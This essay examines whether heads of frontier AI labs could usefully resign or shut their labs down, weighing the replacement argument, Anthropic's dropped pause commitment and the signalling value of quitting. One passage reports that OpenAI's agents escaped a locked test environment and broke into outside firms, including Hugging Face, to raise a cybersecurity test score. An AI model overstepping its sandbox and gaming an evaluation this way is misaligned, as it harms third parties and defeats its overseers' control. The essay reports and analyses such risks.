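# Could the leader of a frontier AI lab quit the race alone? The replacement argument and the evidence

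## What quitting could mean for the head of an AI lab

A frontier lab is one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions in most fields and carry out long tasks on a computer. Several of the people who run these labs say publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe, but they keep building it. A common reason given for not stopping, called the replacement argument, is that stopping would do no good, or would do harm, because someone less careful would take their place. How well this argument holds up depends a good deal on what "stopping" means and who the replacement would be.

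The argument depends on the idea of a race in which each lab fears that slowing down alone would hand the lead to a rival. The rival may be another American company or a Chinese one. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, ruled out a pause in September 2026, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

### Who runs the main labs

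As of December 2026, these people run the main American labs:

- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has Sam Altman as chief executive. Moore (2026), in *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, covered Altman's appearance in that role at Amazon's cloud-computing conference at the start of December.
- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has Dario Amodei as chief executive. Amodei has called for a slowdown. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), the company is meanwhile developing its systems twice as quickly as last year.
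- Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has no chief executive of its own. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations in August, when the co-founder Demis Hassabis became chairman, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. A Chinese-language report from December, 凤凰网's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), gives the same arrangement.
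- At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, and Alexandr Wang sits below him as chief AI officer, as Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, described. Wang leads the unit that builds the models, Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- SpaceX owns what used to be Elon Musk's separate company xAI, and Musk is SpaceX's chief executive. The AI division goes by SpaceXAI. Musk says it will become SpaceXSI, as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported, though Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, found no date for the change.

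These jobs differ in ways that matter for quitting. Altman and Amodei head companies whose business is AI. Wang and Kavukcuoglu each have a boss who would remain if they left, and Zuckerberg and Musk run companies that do a great deal besides AI. Concern about the technology isn't limited to the heads of companies. Wang was running one of the labs trying to build very powerful AI when he wrote in a November essay that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control over AI that improves itself without any constraint, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026).

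### Four acts that all go by the name of quitting

The mildest way to quit is to resign quietly. The leader loses any authority over what the lab trains and releases, but can keep their shares, friendships and good name in the industry. The lab appoints a successor and carries on with the same staff, computers and plans.

Jeff Dean's exit from Google in August 2026 was a quiet one, though Dean was chief scientist and not the head of the lab. After 27 years, Dean left with several colleagues to found a company, Discovery Loop. Google's parent, Alphabet, invested in it and agreed to supply its computing. Dean told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that don't purely serve its finances, but this is mild criticism, and nobody in government would take it as a warning. Someone who leaves quietly may also stay in the field. Discovery Loop aims to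 automate machine learning research, and Nolan notes that two other senior people had left Google for direct rivals, Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic.

A protest resignation is leaving a post and publicly giving an objection to the organisation's conduct as the reason. The leader loses the post and probably a good deal of goodwill too, since former colleagues now face an accusation. The lab can still fill the vacancy, but it can't ignore the accusation as easily. Any good the resignation does has to come through the people who hear that accusation.

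Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left this way in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, accusing both of racing towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's account of the danger. Axios quotes Hubinger putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and conceding that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But Hubinger stayed, and said that Anthropic was trying its best. Since both agree that the danger is extreme, their disagreement about whether to leave has to be about what leaving achieves or what a person may take part in.

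The third act is to stay in the post and order a pause. The lab loses time, revenue and some of its investors' patience, and perhaps its place in the race. The sums at stake are large, and Witman reported a warning from Meta's finance chief that failure of the company's AI bet would be "very, very bad in financial terms". But the lab keeps its people and models, and can start again whenever the leader or a successor decides to.

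OpenAI stopped parts of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped a locked testing environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face, in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman discussed the episode in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), where he also said that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it. The stop was a small unilateral pause, in which one lab halts frontier development while the others continue. It shows that a lab can stop briefly and survive, but nobody can infer much from it about a stop of a year.

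People who promise to pause can usually take the promise back. Anthropic once had a policy that it would stop training past a fixed level of capability unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Semafor reported that the company had replaced this policy with a more flexible one. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The last and most drastic option is to close the company. A June 2026 essay, *A frontier AI company should shut down*, proposes that a leading lab do this and announce that it does not want to be "responsible for building the thing that kills us all". The leader would give up the post, the company and any later say in how AI develops, and the lab's safety research would end too. For those who object to losing the research, the essay suggests a compromise in which the company stays open but stops building frontier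 models, and spends its whole budget on safety and coordination between labs until the money runs out.

After a lab closes, its staff, chips and trained models still exist, and somebody will want them. One reader's comment on *A frontier AI company should shut down* lists ways a closure could go wrong: shareholders might refuse, employees might band together and take the company over, a rival might buy it or hire its people away, or the government might nationalise it. The essay discusses only investors' lawsuits at any length. It takes the view that closing would be lawful for Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose), but is less sure about OpenAI. This is a layman's reading of the law, and it doesn't address the reader's other worries. Closing is the only one of the four acts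 meant to take a lab out of the race for good, but it is also the one a leader is least able to carry out alone.

### Why a lab may want a slowdown and still keep going

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' position using the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle from game theory. In the two-lab example below, labs A and B must each choose whether to slow down or keep going, and neither can bind the other. The illustrative numbers rank the four outcomes for each lab, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

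| | Lab B slows down | Lab B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Lab A keeps going | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing too, or 4 by keeping going and taking the lead. If B keeps going, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by keeping going. Keeping going is therefore better for A whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. So both keep going and get 2 each, although each would have preferred the 3 that comes from slowing down together. This can happen even if neither lab is reckless or dishonest. A chief executive can sincerely ask for a coordinated slowdown, in which several labs or states slow down together by agreement or by law, while still ordering new training runs.

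The result depends on the assumption that a lab's favourite outcome is to race ahead while its rival holds back. Someone who believes that racing could kill everyone might rank the outcomes differently, because the winner of such a race would die with everyone else. If the top two ranks are swapped, slowing together is worth 4 and racing ahead alone is worth 3, so A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If we treat the ranks as amounts and let *p* be the chance that B slows down, slowing brings A 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and keeping going brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing is better when *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each lab will slow down if it trusts the other to do the same.

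What would get the labs to slow down depends on which table is right. In the first, reassurance is useless, and either lab will slow only if something changes the payoffs, such as a law with penalties. In the second, a believable sign that one lab means to stop could be enough to get the other to stop too. Public statements don't reveal which table is right, because a leader facing either one could say, as Altman told reporters, that pacing AI development is "in everyone's interest". Real labs also face more than one rival, and some of those rivals answer to another government, which makes trust harder to build in either case.

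The table doesn't include resigning as an option because its players are companies. When the head of Lab A resigns, Lab A still faces the same choice, but someone else makes it.

### Two replacement arguments

People tend to run two claims together here, and they need different evidence.

In the personal version of the replacement argument, if a careful leader resigns, the lab will put someone less careful in charge. Resigning therefore does no good, or does harm, so the careful leader should stay.

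In the company version of the replacement argument, if a careful lab stops, less careful rivals will overtake it and build the same systems. Stopping therefore does no good, or does harm, so the lab should keep going.

Both are claims about what would have happened if the person or company had chosen otherwise. Judging a resignation requires comparing the lab under its new head with how the lab would have been if the old head had stayed, which nobody can observe.

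Either version can be true while the other is false. If a lab's board would promote a deputy as cautious as the departing chief, and a careless rival is a month behind, the personal version is false because the successor would be no worse. The company version is still true, because closing the lab would put the rival in front almost at once. If instead a lab is two years ahead of everyone, and its careful chief's likely successor cares only about speed, the personal version is true and resigning would do real damage. But closing that lab would keep the most dangerous systems out of the world for up to two years, so the company version is false at least during that time. A chief executive therefore can't cite rival companies as a reason to stay in the post, or an alarming deputy as a reason to keep the lab open.

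The two-year example also shows that the phrase "someone else would build it" leaves out timing, which may matter a lot even if the claim is true. Amodei said in September 2026 that if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels, and developers used the time to advance alignment, "we could greatly reduce the risk", as PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported. On that view, a delay has value even if the same systems arrive in the end. Amodei's company, Anthropic, doubts that one lab can buy so much time. It said in its June 2026 post, quoted by Futurism, that a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs", and by Fudan University's account it held that one lab pausing alone would accomplish much less. A lone pause would still accomplish something, and how much depends on how close behind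 the rivals are.

### Where the disagreement lies

The first of three positions is that a careful leader should stay. Its supporters accept at least one version of the replacement argument and think the lab is safer with a careful person in charge. The second is that the leader should leave or, better still, close the lab. Its supporters doubt that a replacement would be so much worse, and they emphasise the signalling effect, meaning how the sacrifice involved in leaving or closing the lab changes what governments, rivals and the public believe and do. The third is that one leader's choice matters little until labs or governments set limits together. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition along these lines in July 2026. A leader who takes this view can stay or leave with a fairly clear conscience, but can't claim that either choice solves the problem.

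Much of the dispute is about facts. Can the head of a lab stop its work, or would the board, the investors or the staff find another head? Have successors and rival firms been less careful than the people and companies they replaced? When people have quit AI labs, did anything change that would not have changed anyway? A leader could know all these facts and still face the moral question of whether it is all right to build the dangerous thing if someone else really would build it otherwise.

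## The case for staying: someone less careful would take over

A chief executive who fears the technology and keeps building it can defend staying in the post with four premises. In the personal version they are:

1. If the leader resigns, the board will appoint somebody else.
2. The new person will be less careful.
3. How careful the head of the lab is affects how likely a catastrophe is.
4. Resigning would do no other good large enough to make up for the loss.

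If all four premises are true, resigning makes a catastrophe more likely, and a leader who mainly wants to prevent one should stay. Some people think results aren't all that matters here, and the philosopher William MacAskill has written about whether harm and personal integrity change the answer. The premises are mostly claims of fact.

It's hard to dispute that the board will appoint a successor, but "less careful" is vaguer. A careful leader here is one who will delay or cancel a profitable model because it might be dangerous, and who is good at judging when it might be. A successor could share all of the previous leader's fears and still be worse at recognizing danger.

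The claims that a successor would be less careful and that the leader has influence are hard to reconcile with what leaders often tell critics, that competition leaves them no choice. That defense implies that it makes little difference who runs the lab. If so, a careless successor would make little difference, and the leader could leave without doing great harm. The argument for staying works only for leaders who have some real freedom to slow things down, and critics can fairly ask those leaders why they haven't used more of it.

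People often leave out the last premise, which is that leaving wouldn't achieve something better, such as frightening a government into acting. "Someone worse would take over" is a reason to stay only if that premise is true.

The same argument applies to a company, with rival labs in place of the successor. This version also depends on the careful lab making the whole industry safer for as long as it stays in the race.

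### How Anthropic came to drop its promise to pause

Anthropic has written the company version of this argument into its own rules. Its chief executive makes the general case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which describes the idea behind the company as making AI less dangerous overall than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published two months earlier, argues that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

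Amodei thinks that much of a lab's good influence on its rivals comes through recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is weak evidence, because it is a chief executive's testimony about his own company's good influence, but the mechanism is believable. Amodei also concedes that Anthropic has more influence when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

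For more than two years, Anthropic combined this strategy with a promise to stop under certain conditions. It made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules first published in September 2023. Anthropic named levels of ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon, and matched each level with safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready when a model reached a level, the company would pause training or hold the model back. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

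The promise always included an exception, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how it widened. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of the danger levels without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to step in.

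Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first category includes its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on how dangerous its models are and why it has decided to go ahead. It also made some promises that depend on what its competitors do.

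Anthropic's stated reason for giving up the promise is almost exactly the replacement argument, applied to a company. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says in its introduction that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic acted on a forecast about its rivals, not on the experience of pausing and being overtaken.

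Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The amendments since February have been fairly small. In the most relevant one, made in April, Anthropic stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but it no longer says in advance that it will.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put the reasoning more bluntly, telling *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reproduces a longer passage in which Kaplan worries that Anthropic would lose its relevance while others went ahead, when it was adding no risk of its own.

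A lab that trails well behind the leaders may meet that last condition, since building what already exists may add very little risk. The condition is much harder to meet for a lab at the front, whose new models are the most capable anyone has made and give its rivals something to match. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, placed Anthropic at the front when the policy changed. He reads the new version as letting the company reach the danger levels first even when the added risk isn't small.

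Anthropic also had reasons for the change that would apply even if all its rivals were careful. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its danger levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that it was high. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a level, because doing so would trigger huge costs.

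Anthropic also said that it might be impossible to meet the strictest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had judged the highest grade of security for protecting a model "currently not possible". A lab with no rivals could wait until it became possible, so this reason also depends on the race. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, gave his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He expected that meeting such standards in time would mean pausing, potentially for years, and didn't think this a good idea for Anthropic while others carried on.

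Unlike many defenders of staying, Karnofsky takes the last of the four premises seriously. A pause might make the rest of the world take notice, but there is a wide "grey zone" between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince people that it's dangerous. Anthropic switched on stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a great deal of work that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought a lab that paused in this zone would probably look as if it were crying wolf, though he allowed that a pause to "sound the alarm" could be the best option later.

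### What the critics made of it

Williams and Freund, who work at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, disagree with Karnofsky about the alarm. They think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign that the company believed the danger was serious, and might have prompted governments and other labs to act. A published report admitting that the risk is too high wouldn't have the same effect if the company went ahead anyway. They also worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that is too dangerous, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

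Still, they ended up more positive than they began. They had never thought Anthropic very likely to pause, and the escape clause had made the promise conditional from the start. They thought the company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to play down the risk. Openly dropping the promise seemed better to them than either. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't establish whether pausing would be useless, as the company claimed.

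Williams and Freund argued that if no lab can safely stop alone, then by Anthropic's own reasoning the company should push hard for laws that make all of them stop. In early 2026, they thought its efforts fell short. Anthropic has since done more to promote such laws. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's November essay proposed federal legislation that would include limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

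Mowshowitz's main concern is trust. He gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep the promise, and agrees that nobody should pause only because an old document says so. But people had relied on that document. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who would later back Jacob Coxon's account of the danger, once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger replied that he had been describing the policy as it stood then, not claiming that it would never change.

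Mowshowitz also fears that labs will point to a worse competitor to justify taking almost any risk when stopping would hurt them badly. There is nearly always such a competitor. He promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period even though doing so seriously hurt the company.

Whether Anthropic has now done so is debatable. At the end of November 2026, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and alignment work. He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any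 model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was not impressed by the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he makes what he calls an optimistic assumption that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point he fears. A 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days, or 12 weeks.

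Like OpenAI's two-week stop, these delays are too short to show what a year-long one would do, but they count against the more sweeping statements of the company version, in which a lab that holds back alone achieves nothing and loses everything. Anthropic evidently judged that it could give up six weeks and that the delay was worthwhile. The remaining disagreement, over how many weeks a lab can give up, is much narrower.

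### How good would the odds have to be?

Suppose, for illustration, that a leader sees a 0.6 chance of a less careful successor and thinks such a successor would add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, while any other successor would make no difference. Leaving would then raise the risk by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 percentage points on average.

Now suppose that a public exit might set off a slowdown across the labs that would cut the risk by 10 points. If the chance of setting it off is *s*, leaving gains 10*s* points on average. This equals the 1.2 points lost by leaving when 10*s* = 1.2, so *s* = 0.12. A leader should therefore leave if they think the chance is above 12% and stay if they think it is lower.

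More generally, if *q* is the chance that the successor is worse, *d* is the risk that a worse successor adds, and *B* is the risk that the slowdown removes, then the break-even chance is *qd*/*B*. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input changed | Low value | Break-even | High value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the successor is worse (0.6) | 0.3 | 6% | 0.9 | 18% |
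| Risk that a worse successor adds (2 points) | 0.5 points | 3% | 5 points | 30% |
| Risk that a slowdown removes (10 points) | 2 points | 60% | 20 points | 6% |

Doubling *q* or *d* doubles the break-even chance and doubling *B* halves it, so no input matters more than another in the formula itself. But a leader could be more wrong about some inputs than others. The chance of a worse successor can't go above 1, so even a leader who is certain of one needs only a 20% chance of a slowdown to justify leaving. Estimates of the other two inputs could easily be off by a factor of ten. The value of the slowdown changes the answer most in the table, and if a slowdown is worth less than 1.2 points, no chance of causing one is high enough to justify leaving. It is a little odd, then, that people who defend staying talk mostly about the successor.

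The example also leaves out possibilities that could raise or lower the break-even chance. For instance, it allows for a worse successor but not a better one. If there's a 0.2 chance that the successor is more careful and lowers the risk by 2 points, the average increase in risk from leaving falls to (0.6 − 0.2) × 2 = 0.8 points, and the break-even chance falls to 8%.

But a leader can speak out without resigning. Amodei has been calling for a slowdown as chief executive, a position in which many people listen to him. If speaking from the post has a 5% chance of setting off the same slowdown, only the extra chance from leaving counts, so an exit needs a 17% chance of success to break even, rather than 12%. A warning that nobody heeds may also do damage, as Karnofsky feared. If a failed exit makes later warnings less believable and so adds 0.5 points, that effect on its own changes the break-even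 condition to 10*s* − 0.5(1 − *s*) = 1.2, or an *s* of about 16%.

Nobody knows the value of *s*. Karnofsky's doubts date from February 2026, and the situation has changed since. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies that summer, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reported. Amodei came to support a slowdown in September. With rivals already partly persuaded, a dramatic exit might have a better chance of convincing them. But it might also add less, since more people are now giving the same warning without resigning.

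The calculation is different for a company that stops, because the lab's own work both adds and removes risk. Suppose a lab's safety research and good example lower the world's risk by 3 points, but its part in speeding up the race raises it by 2. Closing the lab would then raise risk by 1 point, and if a slowdown would still lower it by 10, the break-even chance of causing one is 10%. If the lab's part in the race adds 4 points instead, closing it lowers risk by 1 point even if nobody else responds. The result for a company therefore depends on which effect is bigger. Amodei concedes that leading the field also accelerates it, so the harmful effect isn't zero, but nobody has measured either one.

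### The successor had a job already

When the leader's successor moves up, their old post also has to be filled or left empty. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, has described this as a chain of replacements. Someone moves into the successor's old post, someone else moves into theirs, and so on until the chain reaches a newcomer to the field or a post that nobody fills. The effect of the leader's departure is the sum of all these changes, plus the effect of whatever the leader does next.

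Suppose that replacing the same leader with someone less careful adds 1.2 points of risk. The successor used to run the lab's safety team, which does worse without her, adding 0.4 points. The old leader goes to advise a government, which removes 0.6. The total is 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.0. But if the successor was instead the best engineer at a reckless rival, and losing her slows that rival enough to remove 0.9 points, the total is 1.2 − 0.9 − 0.6 = −0.3. In that case, the leader's departure makes the world slightly safer, even though the new leader is less careful than the old one.

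People who make the replacement argument also tend to assume that a close substitute is available. A board can always fill the top post, but it can't always find someone as good, and the effect of that depends on what the old leader was good at. If careful judgement is rare among people who could run a lab, losing a leader who has it is worse than the simple comparison suggests. If the leader is instead unusually good at raising money and retaining top researchers, the lab may just slow down under a successor, which people worried about the speed of AI would welcome.

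Scarcity matters even more for the people below the chief. When a skilled researcher leaves the field, pay rises slightly, which draws in some newcomers and leads employers to hire a little less. In the standard model of supply and demand, total employment falls by *D*/(*D* + *S*) of a worker, where *D* and *S* measure how strongly employers and workers respond to pay. If they respond equally, one departure reduces employment by half a researcher. If newcomers take years to train, so that *S* is only a quarter of *D*, it reduces employment by four fifths of a researcher, and the claim that someone else would do the work is mostly false, at least for a while.

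80,000 Hours had encouraged readers to give a lot of weight to what a replacement would do, but it revised that view in 2015, when Todd wrote that replaceability mattered less than the organisation had suggested. A lab's chief executive is an unusual case because there is only one such post and the board will certainly fill it. Even so, someone who compares only the current chief executive and a replacement can misjudge the size of the effect of quitting, and sometimes its direction.

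### Every leader can believe they are the careful one

A more personal objection is that the head of any lab can say the others are worse, and that this is comfortable to believe because it makes staying in a powerful and very well-paid job look like a sacrifice. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully, and their company became another strong competitor in the race.

The company version can't be true of everyone who uses it. If five labs each say they are more careful than the average of the other four, at least one must be wrong, since the least careful lab can't be above the average of the rest. The claim could still be true of two or three. The personal version could be true of all five chiefs, since each could be more careful than the person who would succeed them, but that isn't very likely.

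A leader's belief that they are unusually careful is poor evidence that they are. Suppose that 95% of careful leaders and 80% of careless ones believe this about themselves. Someone who gives a leader a 50% chance of being careful should raise that estimate only to about 54% on learning that the leader feels careful. Allowing for this doubt changes the break-even example a lot. If the successor is as likely to be better as worse, and by the same amount, the replacement does no harm on average, and even a small chance of causing a slowdown is enough to justify leaving.

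Money strengthens the doubt. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was astonished that so much writing about the new policy failed to mention that Amodei was due to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, which it did in November. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected to the reasoning itself, saying that once a lab has decided the race is better with it taking part, "you can never decide not to race". Every new danger makes it seem more important that the careful people stay in.

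Defenders of staying can answer that an argument isn't false just because vain people like it. If careful leaders resign out of modesty while careless ones stay, the outcome is worse. This seems right, but it means a leader needs evidence beyond their own opinion that they are one of the careful ones.

Outside evaluators could help test this argument. In September, Amodei announced a plan to give independent evaluators much the same access to Anthropic as employees have, so that they can check whether the company follows its own safety practices and report incidents. By November, the company had begun working with some. These evaluators could catch a lab that is less careful than it claims. But they couldn't tell whether its rivals are worse without the same access there, which Amodei wants governments to require, and they would have no special knowledge of who the next chief executive might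 be.

As another safeguard, leaders can write down in advance what would make them stop. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky has a document listing the circumstances in which a lone pause would be a good idea. But outsiders can't check a condition that only its author can read, or that depends on what a chief executive believes. The old promise to pause was easier to check. Karnofsky grants that looser policies leave people more room to reason their way to what suits them, but replies that rigid ones can tie a lab to the wrong action when the facts change. Both risks are real. Anthropic's choice reduces the risk from rigidity but leaves the public more exposed to the risk that its leaders are fooling themselves.

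The same suspicion should apply to people who want to leave. Believing that one's resignation would push governments to act is flattering, perhaps more so than believing oneself a bit more careful than a deputy. A leader who discounts the 60% chance of a worse successor to correct for vanity should also discount any hope of beating the 12%.

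## The case for leaving or closing the lab

Anyone who wants a careful lab to close has to believe that closing would change what other people do. In the break-even example, a leader needed at least a 12% chance of setting off a slowdown to justify leaving. In *A frontier AI company should shut down*, Michael Dickens thinks people dismiss this chance too quickly, and finds it hard to believe that politicians would do nothing if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it feared its own product.

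Dickens thinks that closing a lab probably wouldn't get the others to slow down together or lead to sensible laws, but that it is a better bet than racing ahead while doing some safety research on the side. The labs say that competition keeps them from slowing down now, and Dickens asks why that should change later. This is a fair challenge to the case for staying, because a careful lab eventually has to use its place at the front for something. If making AI safe turns out to be hard, the lab will need far more time than the few weeks that labs have so far been willing to give up.

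### Would anyone believe it?

A company can warn about AI without giving anything up. The warning may even help sales, since saying that a product could overpower humanity implies that it is very capable. Closing the lab is what economists call a costly signal, an act so expensive that someone who didn't believe the warning would be unlikely to do it.

Warnings alone have a poor record. In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with dangerous technologies, asked all labs to stop their training runs for six months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) pointed out that tens of thousands of people signed the letter and no lab paused. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors, and said the company expected to slow down or pause if the other leading labs verifiably did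 so too. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) observed that the company was preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) responded scornfully that people had issued similar warnings three years earlier, "yet humans are still around", and that American unemployment was only 4.3%.

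A closure might not have won over these critics, because they doubt the danger itself. Giving up a fortune is good evidence that a company's leaders are frightened, but weaker evidence that they are right to be. One reader of Dickens's essay on LessWrong expected serious people to treat any very costly safety measure as a sign of madness, and the press to be outraged on behalf of the investors. A closure would probably be most persuasive to officials who already half believe in the danger but suspect the labs of exaggerating it for profit.

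The nearest thing to a test came in spring 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding ways to break into software. The company gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post from June, credits this decision with getting governments' attention. For example, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, called for a German AI safety institute, which the post's author had long wanted but thought unlikely.

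The example shows that a lab can affect politics by holding something back, but it's much harder to say how much of the effect came from the sacrifice. Readers replied that the danger was specific and easy to understand, that banks with large security budgets were telling the US Treasury the model was a big deal, and that politicians would otherwise have put the decision down to arrogance or hype. A company that closed because of what a future model might do would have no such demonstration. The post's author answers that by the time anyone could demonstrate a loss of control, it would be too late. That may well be true, but the fear would still be hard to communicate.

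Which lab closes also matters a great deal. David T, a commenter on Dickens's essay, predicted that most people would see the closing lab as a struggling company making "elaborate excuses" for its losses, and that only OpenAI or Anthropic could expect to be taken seriously. Even Anthropic's closure might have looked like surrender in June, because the company was in open conflict with the White House.

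This creates a problem for one of the more detailed plans for giving up the race. Clymer (2025), in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, imagines a responsible developer called Magma, which cares only about preventing catastrophe. If a joint pause is plausible, Magma should always choose it. If it isn't, and Magma is among the leaders, it should stay in the race, where it can do useful research and still drop out later. Magma should let rivals overtake it, and spend its remaining resources on safety and advocacy, only if they are about to leave it decisively behind. Clymer calls this last option "self-destruction" and endorses the rule only tentatively.

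The rule makes sense as a way for a lab to decide how to use its resources, because a lab that is already losing gives up less by stopping. But that also makes its sacrifice less convincing to others. A reader of Clymer's plan guessed that if OpenAI, then in the lead, shut down and said its AI had done something extremely dangerous, there was perhaps a 15% chance that the important players would listen. The same reader thought people would ignore Anthropic, xAI or the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which weren't leading at the time, if they did the same. These are one person's guesses, but if they are roughly right, a lab following Clymer's rule would leave at about the time when leaving had stopped being persuasive.

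A closure could also make people more hostile to AI safety. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, it gave very little explanation, and he was back within days. JoshYou, commenting on *A frontier AI company should shut down*, thinks the episode soured the technology industry on AI safety for about a year, and that a closure would anger far more people, including pro-business politicians. A company that closed could explain itself much better than that board did, but it would still destroy the savings of many people who had never agreed to the sacrifice.

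A leader who only resigns sends a weaker signal than one who closes the lab, because the lab carries on, so investors lose less and the public has less reason to pay attention. But people may assume that the head of a lab knows things they don't. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes the Anthropic engineer Samuel Marks as saying that at AI companies, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If so, a chief executive who left in protest would tell the public more about what people at the top believe than an ordinary researcher such as Jacob Coxon could.

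### What the rivals would do

Dickens hopes that a closure would also show rival labs that restraint is possible. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have both said, in effect, that they would stop if the others did, according to *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, and one lab stopping alone would put some pressure on them to show they meant it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, Axios reported. So at least some of the people a closure would have to persuade already agree about the danger.

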